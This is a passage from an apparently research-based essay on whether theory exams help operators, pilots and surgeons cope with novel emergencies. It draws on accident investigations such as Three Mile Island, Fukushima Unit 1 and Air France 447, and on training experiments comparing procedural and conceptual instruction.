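An operator with a good device model could have recognised the leak from two readings. After the emergency pumps came on, the pressure kept falling while the temperature stayed constant, and the commission thought the crew should have realised from this that they were losing coolant. The falling pressure also brought the water closer to boiling, and once water boils in the reactor, the pressuriser level no longer shows how much water the reactor holds. But nothing on the control panel combined the two readings to warn of boiling, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of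 technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and was puzzled too, because he had never seen a high pressuriser level with low pressure.

The President's Commission put much of the blame on training. It found that the training programme paid too little attention to the principles of reactor safety, and that even senior operators did not understand the plant deeply enough to cope with such a confusing event. The operators were broadly familiar with boiling in the coolant, but nobody had specifically trained them in its dangers. The simulator they practised on could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell.

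Operators at Three Mile Island already had to take a theory exam before the accident, but it had not identified those who could use the theory. The accident is therefore not a simple argument for adding such exams. The commission found that candidates from the plant had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing exams and operating tests. A candidate could fail whole sections, including the one on emergency procedures, and still pass on their overall average. The commission also thought the exams might be doing harm, because the company tended to treat a pass as proof of good training.

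There is also a good case that the crew mainly lacked a correct instruction. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level also rose there as the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and since the reactor was running at only 9 percent power, no serious harm followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to give operators clear instructions. The company sent none out in the 13 months before Three Mile Island, and the commission believed that heeding the warning could have prevented the accident. Three Mile Island's owner had also not followed one of its own rules, which required operators to close the backup valve when the pipe below the relief valve was hotter than 130°F. The pipe had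 been well above that for weeks. Closing the backup valve would have prevented the stuck relief valve from draining the reactor.

A former operator makes the same case more strongly in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, arguing that the crew cut the emergency cooling because their training and poor procedures prescribed that response to the symptoms they saw. This fits Rasmussen's account of operators who treat a reading as a sign that triggers a known response. The emergency was new to this crew, but the industry had already had a similar incident. A better rule would have been enough to deal with the emergency, but someone had to understand the earlier incident to write that rule.

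NRC inspectors concluded that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their procedure for a loss of coolant. The commission answered that the crew had no reason to open that procedure, because for more than two hours they did not know they were losing coolant. It added that the procedure was misleading anyway.

### The reforms after Three Mile Island

The NRC's reforms addressed both explanations by requiring operators to learn more theory and by making the handling of emergencies depend less on it. The NRC's *Task I.A.2*, part of its record of the post-accident action plan, lists new training in heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics. Operators also had to learn how to use the plant's systems when the core is badly damaged. Candidates for an operator's licence had to spend three months in the control room as an extra person on shift.

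The written exam became harder to pass for operators with large gaps in their knowledge. The commission had recommended that operators have to pass every section. The NRC's *Reactor Operator License Examination* (1985), a paper set for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, required at least 70 percent in each of four equally weighted sections and 80 percent overall. One section covered reactor principles, thermodynamics, heat transfer and fluid flow. The others covered plant design, instruments and controls, and procedures. Candidates had six hours to write out their answers, whereas today's exam is multiple-choice.

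Simulators became part of the licensing test, and plants acquired ones that matched their own control rooms. Crews could now practise responding to the combination of readings that had misled the operators in 1979.

The new emergency procedures changed what operators needed to understand. The old ones were event-based, with separate procedures for a leak and a broken steam pipe, so the crew had to decide which event they were facing. With symptom-based procedures, the crew uses the readings to check a few functions that keep any reactor safe, such as keeping the coolant well below its boiling point, and restores whichever one is failing, whatever the cause. Soon after the accident, the NRC told plants with similar reactors to keep the emergency pumps running until the coolant was at least 50°F below boiling. Under that rule, Frederick could not have cut the flow, and he would not have needed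 to know that a valve was open.

These procedures move much of the reasoning from the control room to engineers who have months to do it. The engineers can also be wrong. In April 1979 the NRC required operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two main coolant pumps running after the emergency pumps had started, but in July it told them to switch the main pumps off. Even a good symptom-based procedure depends on someone noticing that an instrument is faulty or that an instruction makes no sense in the circumstances.

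The NRC also required a shift technical advisor, an engineer on duty who does not operate the controls. The advisor has a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent training, and has studied how the plant behaves in accidents. While the operators carry out the procedures, the advisor works out what is happening. This lets a crew have the understanding it needs without every operator learning more theory. In 1985 the NRC allowed a senior operator with the engineering background to serve as the advisor as well.

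Nobody can say how much the harder exams contributed, because training, simulators, procedures, control rooms and staffing all changed within a few years. The NRC asked a panel of reactor specialists what reviewing and upgrading training would achieve. The panel estimated that it would reduce operator error by 17 percent and maintenance error by 28 percent, at a cost of about $691 million over the remaining lives of 143 plants. These figures were expert judgements, not measurements, and they covered training as a whole without separating theory from practice.

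### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011

At Fukushima the missing knowledge was more specific. Unit 1 had isolation condensers, which cool a shut-down reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor passes through pipes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back into the reactor by gravity. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*, the tank in such a system needs refilling after about eight hours.

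The condensers started automatically after the earthquake of March 11, 2011. They cooled the reactor so fast that the crew shut them off and then ran one of them intermittently. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami flooded the plant and cut off both alternating-current and battery power. The control panel went dark, and the crew could no longer see whether the condenser valves were open.

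The operators could have worked out that the valves had probably closed. The condenser pipes run outside the reactor's containment, so engineers had fitted valves that shut if a pipe broke, and had designed the control circuit to send the same closing signal if it lost battery power. This guarded against a radioactive leak, but it also cut off the cooling. The Science Council of Japan (2017) concluded that the valves closed almost completely when the power failed, and that the condenser did not work from then on.

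Some battery power returned later that afternoon. According to an analysis by TEPCO, the plant's owner, recounted in Nuclear Engineering International, operators saw from the indicator lamps that two valves on one condenser were closed. They opened the valves at 6:18 p.m., and steam appeared outside but soon died away. Seven minutes after opening the valves, the crew closed one of them again, fearing that the condenser's tank had run dry. When workers measured the tank in October, it was still 65 percent full. The steam more likely stopped because two other valves, inside the containment, were almost shut.

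*The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Investigation Committee set up by the Japanese government, drew on plant data, alarm records and the operators' logbooks and memos. In an interim report in December 2011, the committee had already found that none of the operators on duty had ever run the condenser. It also found that managers at the site's emergency centre and at TEPCO's head office did not understand how the valves responded to a loss of power, and continued to believe that the condenser was cooling the reactor. The committee severely criticised this because the condenser was one of the plant's main safety systems.

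This accident is probably the strongest case for theory exams. A written exam could easily test whether operators know what an isolation condenser's valves do when the batteries fail, and the crew needed that knowledge within minutes. It might still not have saved the reactor, because the valves inside the containment needed alternating current and the crew could not have opened them from the control room. But they would have gained time by knowing in the afternoon that the reactor had no cooling and needed water from another source. By TEPCO's calculations, the water had fallen to the top of the fuel by about the time the lamps came back on, and fire engines did not start pumping water in until early the next morning. Regular practice with the condenser could also have taught the crew how its valves behave when the batteries fail.

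### Air France 447, 2009

The pilots of Air France 447 had almost certainly learned in their first weeks of flying that a wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. On June 1, 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, with the captain resting and two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that feed the airspeed indicators, and the autopilot disconnected. One copilot pulled the nose up. The airplane climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the sea about three and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

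The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011), a summary of an interim report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, notes that the stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the airplane fell at 10,000 feet a minute. With the nose up and the engines at high power, a stall is almost the only explanation for such a fall. Yet neither copilot mentioned the warning or said the word "stall". Two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot who was flying said he had the impression they were going at a crazy speed, and he briefly extended the brakes on the wings.

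The warning was confusing. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air and the warning stopped. When the copilot rightly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The pilots had no display of the angle.

The copilots may also have relied on a fact that was no longer true. In the A330's normal mode, normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the airplane. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the airplane switched to alternate law, which lacks that protection. The copilot who was not flying read out the change within seconds, but the two did not discuss what it meant. According to the flight-training site Code7700, it is understandable that pilots who spend all their time in normal law would still assume that the airplane could not stall. If so, the copilots knew both pieces of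 the device model but did not connect them.

In its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the BEA found that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, and that neither called for that procedure. It concluded that the crew never diagnosed the stall. The likely reasons it gave included too little exposure to stall warnings in training, possible confusion with flying too fast, and the difficulty of grasping what alternate law implied. It recommended that pilots' recurrent training include practical exercises to make sure they understood the theory, particularly flight mechanics.

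That recommendation is close to Bainbridge's view that people have to learn theory by using it. A theory exam would hardly have helped, since any airline pilot can write down what a stall is and how to recover from one. The copilots failed to recognise a stall at night, without reliable airspeed readings, in an airplane they thought was protected from stalling. Simulator studies can test whether ordinary airline pilots would do better.

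### Qantas 32, 2010

Successes are harder to learn from because investigators seldom ask what a successful crew knew. On November 4, 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst at about 7,000 feet after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged the fuel, hydraulic, electrical and braking systems. The crew spent most of an hour working through a long series of computer-generated failure messages, then calculated whether they could stop on the runway. They landed with all 469 people unhurt.

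The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, credits the crew with managing the situation and completing the required actions for many system failures. Their preliminary report highlighted the crew's thorough and systematic approach, according to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* (2010). Both descriptions are mostly of people following procedures well.

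In one decision, the crew does seem to have used a device model. Some messages called for them to move fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, but they chose not to because they were not sure the damaged fuel system was still intact. A pilot who knew only the procedure would have transferred the fuel, possibly into a leaking tank. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said that he gave up on the list of failures, asked which systems still worked, and pictured a simple airplane built from those. This also takes a good knowledge of the systems, though it is his own account of why he succeeded.

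The Qantas crew had many other advantages. There were five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three, because a check captain was assessing de Crespigny and another was supervising the assessment. They could share the work and question each other. The weather was good, a long runway was close by, the fragments hit nobody, and a brief fire in the wing went out by itself. The crew also had time, because the airplane could still fly on its remaining engines, whereas the Air France copilots had less than a minute before their airplane stalled. System knowledge probably helped the Qantas crew avoid at least one mistake, but we can't conclude from this case that they would have crashed without it.

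### Bile duct injuries

Surgery has an unusually large collection of cases. Surgeons commonly remove a diseased gallbladder by keyhole surgery, watching on a screen. They clip and cut the cystic duct, a short tube connecting the gallbladder to the main bile duct. Sometimes a surgeon mistakes the main duct for the cystic duct and cuts it, an injury that can need major reconstruction. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* puts the rate of these injuries at 0.3 to 0.7 percent, three times the rate in open surgery.

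In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (2003), Way and colleagues analysed 252 bile duct injuries using medical records, X-ray images and, for 22 operations, the original video. They attributed 97 percent of the injuries primarily to a visual illusion and found faults in technical skill in only 3 percent. Errors of knowledge and judgement contributed to some injuries, but the researchers did not consider them the primary cause. In the most common type of injury, the surgeon deliberately cut the main duct, believing it was the cystic duct, and many of the surgeons' written reports described the operation as routine.

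These surgeons knew the anatomy and could have identified the ducts on an examiner's diagram, but they misperceived which duct was in front of them. *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Associated with Anomalies* highlights another of Way's findings, that surgeons did not correct themselves even when they noticed something irregular. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island attributed the hot pipe to an old leak. In both cases, people fitted the odd details to what they already believed. More knowledge can make this easier, because an expert has more explanations to choose from.

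The main remedy surgeons adopted is a rule called the critical view of safety. Before cutting anything, the surgeon clears away enough tissue to see that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Like a symptom-based procedure, the rule requires the surgeon to check a visible condition instead of trusting a diagnosis. But *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025*, from a referral hospital in the Himalayan foothills, reports that major injuries still occur at a consistent rate after more than three decades. Inflammation or scarring can make the view impossible to obtain, and a surgeon under an illusion may believe they have obtained it.

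The 97 percent figure deserves some caution. The researchers set out to analyse the injuries using the psychology of perception, and had to infer from records written afterwards what most of the surgeons had seen. They also studied only operations that ended in injury. If surgeons who understand unusual anatomy better more often become suspicious and stop in time, the sample would leave out those operations and make knowledge look less important than it is.

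### Hindsight and missing comparisons

None of the accident reports shows how often crews with good understanding fail or how often crews with poor understanding cope. Both rates are needed to tell whether understanding prevents accidents, but investigators usually see only the failures. Suppose eight out of ten crews in accidents had a poor device model. If eight out of ten crews everywhere had an equally poor one, the finding would be no evidence that understanding made a difference.

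The Air France investigation came closest to comparing crews. The BEA looked at 13 earlier flights on which similar Airbuses had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. All of them landed safely, so the Air France copilots did unusually badly. But nobody tested what the other crews knew about stalls or alternate law. They may have understood more, or they may have just left the controls alone until the readings came back.

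Investigators also know how the accident turned out. Anyone who knows that the relief valve was open can easily see that a 285°F pipe was the vital clue. The operators saw it among more than 100 alarms, on a pipe that had been running at nearly 200°F for weeks. Hindsight makes the necessary reasoning look easier than it was, so failing to do it looks more like ignorance. A knowledge gap is also a convenient finding because it leads to a recommendation for more training, which a regulator can carry out.

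The operators, pilots and surgeons in these cases had all qualified before the event, and the Three Mile Island operators had earned above-average marks. The cases show that people could pass the exams of their time and still misread an emergency. They cannot show that the exams were useless, because candidates who failed were not allowed to do the work, and some of them might have done worse.

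## Experiments that taught theory to some trainees and not to others

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can compare trainees who were taught how a system works with trainees who were taught only the steps for operating it. They give both groups problems that neither has practised. If understanding helps in novel emergencies, the first group should do better. It did much better in some experiments and no better in others.

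### An invented control panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, had 40 people learn to operate a box with a power switch, a selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Half the participants, the rote group, learned ten sequences of steps, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. The other half learned the same sequences but first studied a device model, a story borrowed from *Star Trek* in which the box fired a starship's energy weapons, called phasers. Power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, which stored it, and the operator selected which accumulator fed the phasers. A diagram showed what each control did and which part each light monitored. Before going on, these participants had to pass what was in effect a small theory exam, a multiple-choice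 quiz on which they had to answer every question correctly.

The model group took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group. Over three tests, the last a week later, the model group responded correctly 80 percent of the time and the rote group 67 percent. The model group was also typically about 20 percent faster. Some procedures contained needless steps, and after a week the model group skipped them in 48 percent of possible cases, compared with 16 percent for the rote group.

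However, learning the device model took 1,141 seconds on average and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At that rate, the training time saved would have equaled the time spent learning the model after about 15 procedures.

This first study provides little evidence about novel emergencies, because the participants had learned a procedure for every malfunction. In a second study, ten new people, five with the device model and five without, received no procedures and had to work them out while thinking aloud. The experimenters counted every switch movement and button press as an action. Those with the device model took an average of 7.4 actions to find their first working procedure, which required at least seven. Four of the five without it found a procedure that required only five actions, but they took an average of 26 to find it. On the first malfunction, the group without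 the device model tried an average of 46.6 actions, compared with 9.8 for the group with it.

By their last round of malfunctions, both groups needed about eight actions. People without a device model worked through the controls from left to right or tried every combination, and three of the five suspected the experimenter of tricking them. Trial and error was good enough because a wrong move did no harm, but the operators at Three Mile Island could not have tried 46 combinations of valves and pumps to see what happened.

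Trainees who learned the device model did not always reason well, either. In one malfunction in the first study, the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire. The fault had to be in the phasers, so trying the other accumulator could not help, but about 80 percent of the model group tried it anyway, as did 90 percent of the rote group. The model group was also more likely to decide wrongly that the phasers could not fire and give up without pressing the button. This mistake made up 28 percent of its errors, compared with 5 percent of the rote group's.

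### Connections and principles

The participants with the device model had learned an entertaining story, some reasons for the design, and how the parts and controls were connected. Kieras (1984) separated these in a follow-up with 30 people, reported in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. Everyone had to work out how to make the light flash in ten situations, eight of which involved a broken part.

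| What participants learned first | People | Average actions per situation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the device worked | 5 | 24.3 |
| The physics of phasers, but nothing about the controls | 5 | 17.7 |
| How parts and controls connect, with the *Star Trek* story | 10 | 6.3 |
| How parts and controls connect, without the story | 10 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections cut the number of actions by more than two-thirds, but Kieras found no significant effect of the fantasy material. Extra study time does not explain why the connections helped, because the people who studied the physics read a text of about the same length and also passed a quiz on it. They used fewer actions than people who had learned nothing, and with only five people in each of these groups, Kieras could easily have missed a modest benefit.

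Kieras concluded that knowledge of how a device works helps when a person can use it to infer the steps for operating the device, and that this knowledge can be quite superficial. He and Bovair gave the telephone as an example of a device for which such knowledge is useless, because the steps are few and obvious. They also suggested that an expert who knows procedures for a wide range of faults may seldom need to know how the device works, except in situations those procedures do not cover.

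General principles may still help operators despite this result. The physics taught here was invented, with "energon rings" and vector bosons, and nobody could have used it to decide which button to press. An operator can, by contrast, use real thermodynamics to work out when coolant will boil. The successful groups also relied on a principle, that power flows along a path and stops where the path is broken, but they probably knew it before they arrived. The result shows only that a device model and principles can differ greatly in value, and that principles are of little use to someone who cannot connect them to the controls.

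### Theory that made no difference

The strongest evidence against theory exams comes from *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985). The experiment used PLANT, a computer simulation that Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, describe as a series of tanks connected by valves. The operator supervises the flow of fluid through the tanks and tries to make as much of an unspecified product as possible while valves and other parts fail. One group received minimal instructions. A second also received principles explaining how the changing quantities in the system affect one another. A third received operating procedures instead of principles, and a fourth received both.

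A written test at the end showed that the groups differed in what they knew, but the kind of instruction had no effect on how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The only benefit came from procedures, which helped people keep the system steadier.

Most training experiments examine whether understanding helps, but not whether an exam can detect it. Morris and Rouse gave trainees both a written test and unfamiliar failures to handle in the same experiment, and the differences in knowledge that the test detected did not appear to help them handle the failures. A certifier relying on such a test could have passed one group and failed another that handled unfamiliar failures equally well.

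Morris (1983) reports in *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, a dissertation on the PLANT experiment, that the fourth group had also learned how the principles related to the procedures. A teacher would do this to make theory usable, but it still did not improve the diagnosis of unfamiliar failures. Morris recommended being "judicious" about including theory in training, and helping operators to use the knowledge they already have. She also recommended that evaluations of operators combine verbal questions with experience on the real or simulated process.

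Other researchers drew similar lessons. Jelsma and Bijlstra thought the results from PLANT and two simpler simulations suggested that traditional operator training gives theory far more weight than it deserves, though they warned that such simplified tasks may give less valid results. Shepherd (1992) thought teaching process knowledge could help trainees learn the names of parts, see the reasons for safety measures and stay motivated, but saw a danger of overemphasising it.

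Older experiments had mixed results. *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) cites Crossman and Cooke (1974) and Shepherd and colleagues (1977) as evidence that people who learned procedures did as well as people who learned principles, and sometimes better, even on new faults. But it also cites Patrick and Haines (1988), who gave one group rules for diagnosing faults and another a "technical story" about how the components worked. The two groups did equally well on familiar faults, but the group with the technical story did better on new ones.

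### A spacecraft's air supply

Sauer and colleagues ran their own experiment on a more demanding simulation, the Cabin Air Management System. Automatic controllers keep a spacecraft's oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and a change in one of these variables affects the others. The operator steps in when something fails. Twenty-five people, most of them engineering or chemistry students, trained for about six hours on the same faults. The instructors told one group to follow the procedures in a fault-finding guide and declined to explain how the subsystems interacted. They asked the other group to predict the symptoms of each fault and explain what had happened, and corrected their mistakes. Both groups could use the guide.

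The test included practised faults, new faults of a similar type, and control panel failures, which come fairly close to a novel emergency. In a control panel failure, the controls the operator would normally use stopped working, and so did the repair function. If the cooler failed, for instance, the operator had to realise that letting in liquid nitrogen would also cool the cabin.

The researchers based their analysis on the 17 people who returned for a second test eight months later. The table gives the percentage of time that cabin conditions were outside the safe range.

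| Type of fault | System training, first test | Procedure training, first test | System training, 8 months later | Procedure training, 8 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New, similar type | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Control panel failure | 12.4 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The system-trained group did better on both kinds of unfamiliar fault, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few people, the analyses had a 12 to 52 percent chance of detecting a real effect, so the experiment is only weak evidence that system training does not help.

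The system-trained group understood the system better, scoring 2.6 out of 6 on system knowledge at the first test, compared with 0.7 for the procedure-trained group. The researchers attributed the small difference in performance to system-trained people switching more subsystems to manual control than they could manage and sometimes intervening without good reason. They suspected overconfidence but had not measured it. If they were right, operators who understand a system may also need to learn when not to intervene.

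System training seemed to last better. After eight months without practice, the procedure-trained group took 131 seconds to identify a fault, up from 92, though it remained about as accurate. The system-trained group's time barely changed, from 109 to 113 seconds, despite Bainbridge's worry that operators would forget theory they did not use.

*Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007) reported a clearer benefit on the same simulation. The system-trained group controlled the cabin better, especially when the faults were complex or less familiar. The procedure-trained group did better on lower-priority tasks, and noise disturbed it less. Training again lasted six hours, and the three-hour test, with noise in the middle hour, matched the first test session of the earlier experiment. The trainees were probably the same people, so the two papers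 should not count as separate experiments. Sauer and colleagues had used only the first hour of that session, and a longer test is more likely to reveal a real difference.

General strategies for thinking about faults may be a quicker alternative to theory. In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance* (2008), Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues tested this with 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies. All of them spent about four hours learning the air-supply simulation. For 25 minutes of that time, one group learned six rules of thumb for diagnosing faults and controlling the system, while the other heard about how space agencies select astronauts. A week later, the group that had learned the rules diagnosed faults better, but was more tired and did worse on secondary tasks. This gives some support to Bainbridge's proposal to teach general strategies, and suggests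 that better diagnosis does not always require more knowledge of the machine.

### Pilots and medical students

Theory seems to have helped pilots more when the task was unusual, although the evidence is thin. In *Effects of Conceptual Training and Procedural Training*, Dattel, Kossuth and colleagues taught holding patterns to 20 private pilots who had never learned to fly by instruments. A holding pattern is an oval course that an airplane flies while it waits for permission to continue. One group studied the steps twice, while the other studied them once and also learned why pilots fly these patterns and how the elements fit together. All the pilots then flew an ordinary pattern and an unusual one in a simulator while answering questions about their situation.

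The pilots who had studied only the steps took 2.3 seconds to answer in the ordinary pattern and 5.6 in the unusual one. Those with conceptual training took 4.5 seconds in the ordinary pattern and 2.5 in the unusual one, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures come from only 16 pilots, because the researchers lost the data from four others to technical problems. The paper also gives an F value (the test statistic) that does not match its p value. Most importantly, the experiment measured how quickly the pilots answered questions, not how well they flew. But Dattel and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, published in 2009, reviewing concepts improved pilots' landings in unusual conditions but not in ordinary ones.

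Experiments in medicine have been larger. In *Why Content and Cognition Matter* (2019), Cheung, Kulasegaram and colleagues randomly assigned 66 medical students to one of three videos about lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. The first video showed only the steps. The second explained the anatomy and equipment before showing the steps. The third gave the reason for each step as it came up. For example, the slanted edge of the needle should face the patient's side so that it spreads the fibres of the membrane around the spinal fluid instead of cutting them, and less fluid leaks out afterwards.

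The students practised for an hour on a model of a healthy patient lying on one side. A week later, they repeated this case and then faced a new one, an obese patient who was too ill to lie down and had to sit upright. The explanations clearly taught the students some concepts, as the three groups averaged 2.7, 4.1 and 6.0 on a 13-point written test. But the groups did not differ significantly on the new patient, averaging about 16.3, 15.5 and 16.2 out of 30.

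The researchers nevertheless reported that the explanations improved transfer, the use of learning in a different situation. They based this on a mediation analysis, which separates the part of a video's effect that goes through conceptual knowledge from the rest. The third group scored 3.28 points higher than the first on the written test, and each extra point on that test went with 1.24 more points on the new patient. Multiplying the two gives an indirect benefit of about 4.1 points, but the rest of the effect was about −4.2 points, so the total was slightly below zero. One possible reason is that students had 25 minutes to study their video, so the first group, whose video had no explanations and lasted 14 minutes, could watch most of it twice. The other videos lasted more than 20 minutes.

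The indirect benefit is also uncertain because Cheung and colleagues randomly assigned students to videos, but not to levels of conceptual knowledge. Brighter or keener students may have both learned more concepts and handled the needle better. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding what to teach, but less so for an examiner, because a theory exam could identify people who will cope with unfamiliar cases even if the theory isn't why they cope.

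How people learn a principle also affects whether they can use it. In *Contexts, concepts and cognition*, Kulasegaram, Chaudhary and colleagues (2017) taught 90 undergraduates, two of whom did not finish, three principles of physiology, including one about smooth and turbulent flow in fluids. Half of the students also received an everyday analogy for each principle. Some practised on cases from a single organ system, such as the lungs, and others on cases from two or three. The students then explained new cases, and raters scored each explanation from 0 to 3.

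| Training | Cases from familiar organ systems | Cases from new organ systems |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with one organ system | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| Practice with two | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Practice with three | 1.04 | 1.07 |

Students who practised on a single organ system did best on problems about familiar organ systems and worst on problems about new ones. The analogies also raised the average score on new organ systems from 0.86 to 1.06. In a second experiment, Kulasegaram and colleagues found that analogies and varied practice led students to classify new problems by the underlying principle instead of by surface features.

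Because all the students learned the principles, this experiment compares ways of teaching theory and cannot show whether teaching theory is better than not teaching it. The students also only explained cases, without treating anyone. Before the transfer test, they all had to score at least 8 out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz about the principles, but they then averaged only about 1 point out of 3 when explaining new cases. This is awkward for theory exams, because many students who remembered the principles still could not apply them well.

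Explaining a rule may not help people apply it to new cases. In *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning*, Beeler, Ziegler and colleagues (2023) taught medical students a three-point checklist for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs. One group also learned how changes in the tissue produce each sign on the list, while the other spent this time summarising the checklist. The analysis included 115 students. Right after training, those who had learned the explanations did somewhat better on photographs they had already seen, with 75 percent correct compared with 69 percent. They did no better on new photographs, then or in a later test. But Beeler and colleagues describe an experiment by Baghdady and colleagues on dental X-rays, in which students who learned the biology behind the abnormalities made better diagnoses than students who learned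 only a list of features or a procedure.

### Explaining the conflict

One explanation, which only partly fits the experiments, is that theory helps when trainees can use it to work out what to do, and not otherwise.

| Experiment | Extra teaching | Can trainees work out the action from it? | Result on unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieras and Bovair, second study | How parts and controls connect | Yes | Far fewer trial actions |
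| Kieras, physics group | Invented physics | No | No significant benefit |
| Morris and Rouse | How quantities in the system affect one another | Partly | No benefit |
| Sauer and colleagues | How subsystems affect one another | Yes | Small difference, not significant |
| Hockey and colleagues, probably the same trainees | How subsystems affect one another | Yes | Better control of the cabin |
| Cheung and colleagues | Reasons for each step | Partly | No overall benefit |
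| Beeler and colleagues | Why the signs on a checklist indicate cancer | No | No benefit |

The melanoma result fits well because knowing why a sign indicates cancer does not help a student see whether the sign is present in a photograph. The surgeons who cut the wrong bile duct had a similar problem.

The result for Morris's fourth group is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because that group learned principles, procedures and the relationships between them. The teaching may not have tied the theory closely enough to the actions, but one could say that after any disappointing result. Only Kieras tested the explanation directly, by varying the kind of theory people learned about the same device, and that device was very simple.

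Differences in the systems' complexity probably explain some of the remaining conflict between the results. The phaser panel had few parts and didn't change while the user was thinking. PLANT and the cabin simulation kept changing while the operator reasoned, and in the cabin, correcting one thing could upset another. Kieras and Bovair themselves warned that the device model of a very complex system might be too complex to be worth learning. If they are right, teaching theory has helped most in experiments on simple systems, which are the least like a reactor or an airliner.

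The experiments therefore give much more support to exam questions about how the parts of a system connect, where the operator can act on the answer, than to questions that only require the candidate to state a law of thermodynamics. One example of the better-supported kind is what an isolation condenser's valves do when the batteries fail, which is the knowledge that was missing at Fukushima.

All of this evidence comes from people who were new to the task. Most had a few hours of training or less, and most took their last test within about a week. Professional operators train for months or years, which gives them time to connect principles with their machine, so short experiments may underestimate how much theory can help. But professionals also know many more procedures, so they need theory in fewer situations. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more without watching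 qualified crews face a surprise.

The experiments also varied what trainees were taught, not whether they had to pass an exam. An exam can make candidates study harder and keeps out those who fail. None of these experiments measured either effect, so even if they consistently found that theory lessons do not help, they would not show whether a theory exam does.

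## How qualified pilots, reactor crews and surgical teams handle simulated surprises

Other researchers have put qualified professionals in simulators and changed the emergencies they faced. In most of the pilot studies, the pilots know the emergency well but are not warned that it is coming. Reactor crews have faced simulated accidents that their written procedures did not fully fit, which is closer to a novel emergency.

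### Practised emergencies without warning

Airline pilots' checks use standard scenarios, so pilots can usually predict what will go wrong and when. To test how much this helps them, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 active Boeing 747 pilots emergencies from their training. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came in the usual way, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society release. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven, an airline pilot, thought that ordinary drills don't require pilots to recognise an emergency in the many forms it can take.

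A check that all 18 pilots pass cannot tell an examiner which of them will struggle later.

The FAA got more detailed figures from research that was mainly about how simulators should model a stall. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014) briefed 45 airline pilots qualified on the Boeing 737 on the current recovery procedure, in which pushing the nose down until the stall warning stops takes priority over levelling the wings and adding power. They then told the pilots that the first flight, an approach to Reagan National Airport, was only for getting used to the simulator. At 2,100 feet a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and the airplane stalled. All 45 pilots agreed afterwards that this had surprised them.

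Only 10 pilots carried out the whole procedure correctly, and only 19 held the nose down until the warning stopped. Everyone recovered, but one pilot rolled the airplane to 90 degrees. Another started about 1,950 feet above the ground and lost nearly 1,700 feet. He had applied full power and, much like one of the Air France 447 copilots, pulled the nose up, all while saying "get the nose down, get the nose down." He later said that he had known what to do but could not make himself do it, so he would have given an oral examiner the right answer.

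The same pilots did well in announced stalls at the end of the session, where instructors rated them better than 2 on average on a scale from 1 (best) to 6. The lack of surprise explains only part of the improvement, because the pilots had also practised the recovery in between. Many had also spent years using an older procedure, in which they added power and tried to lose as little height as possible, and some probably fell back on it.

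### The same stall, expected and unexpected

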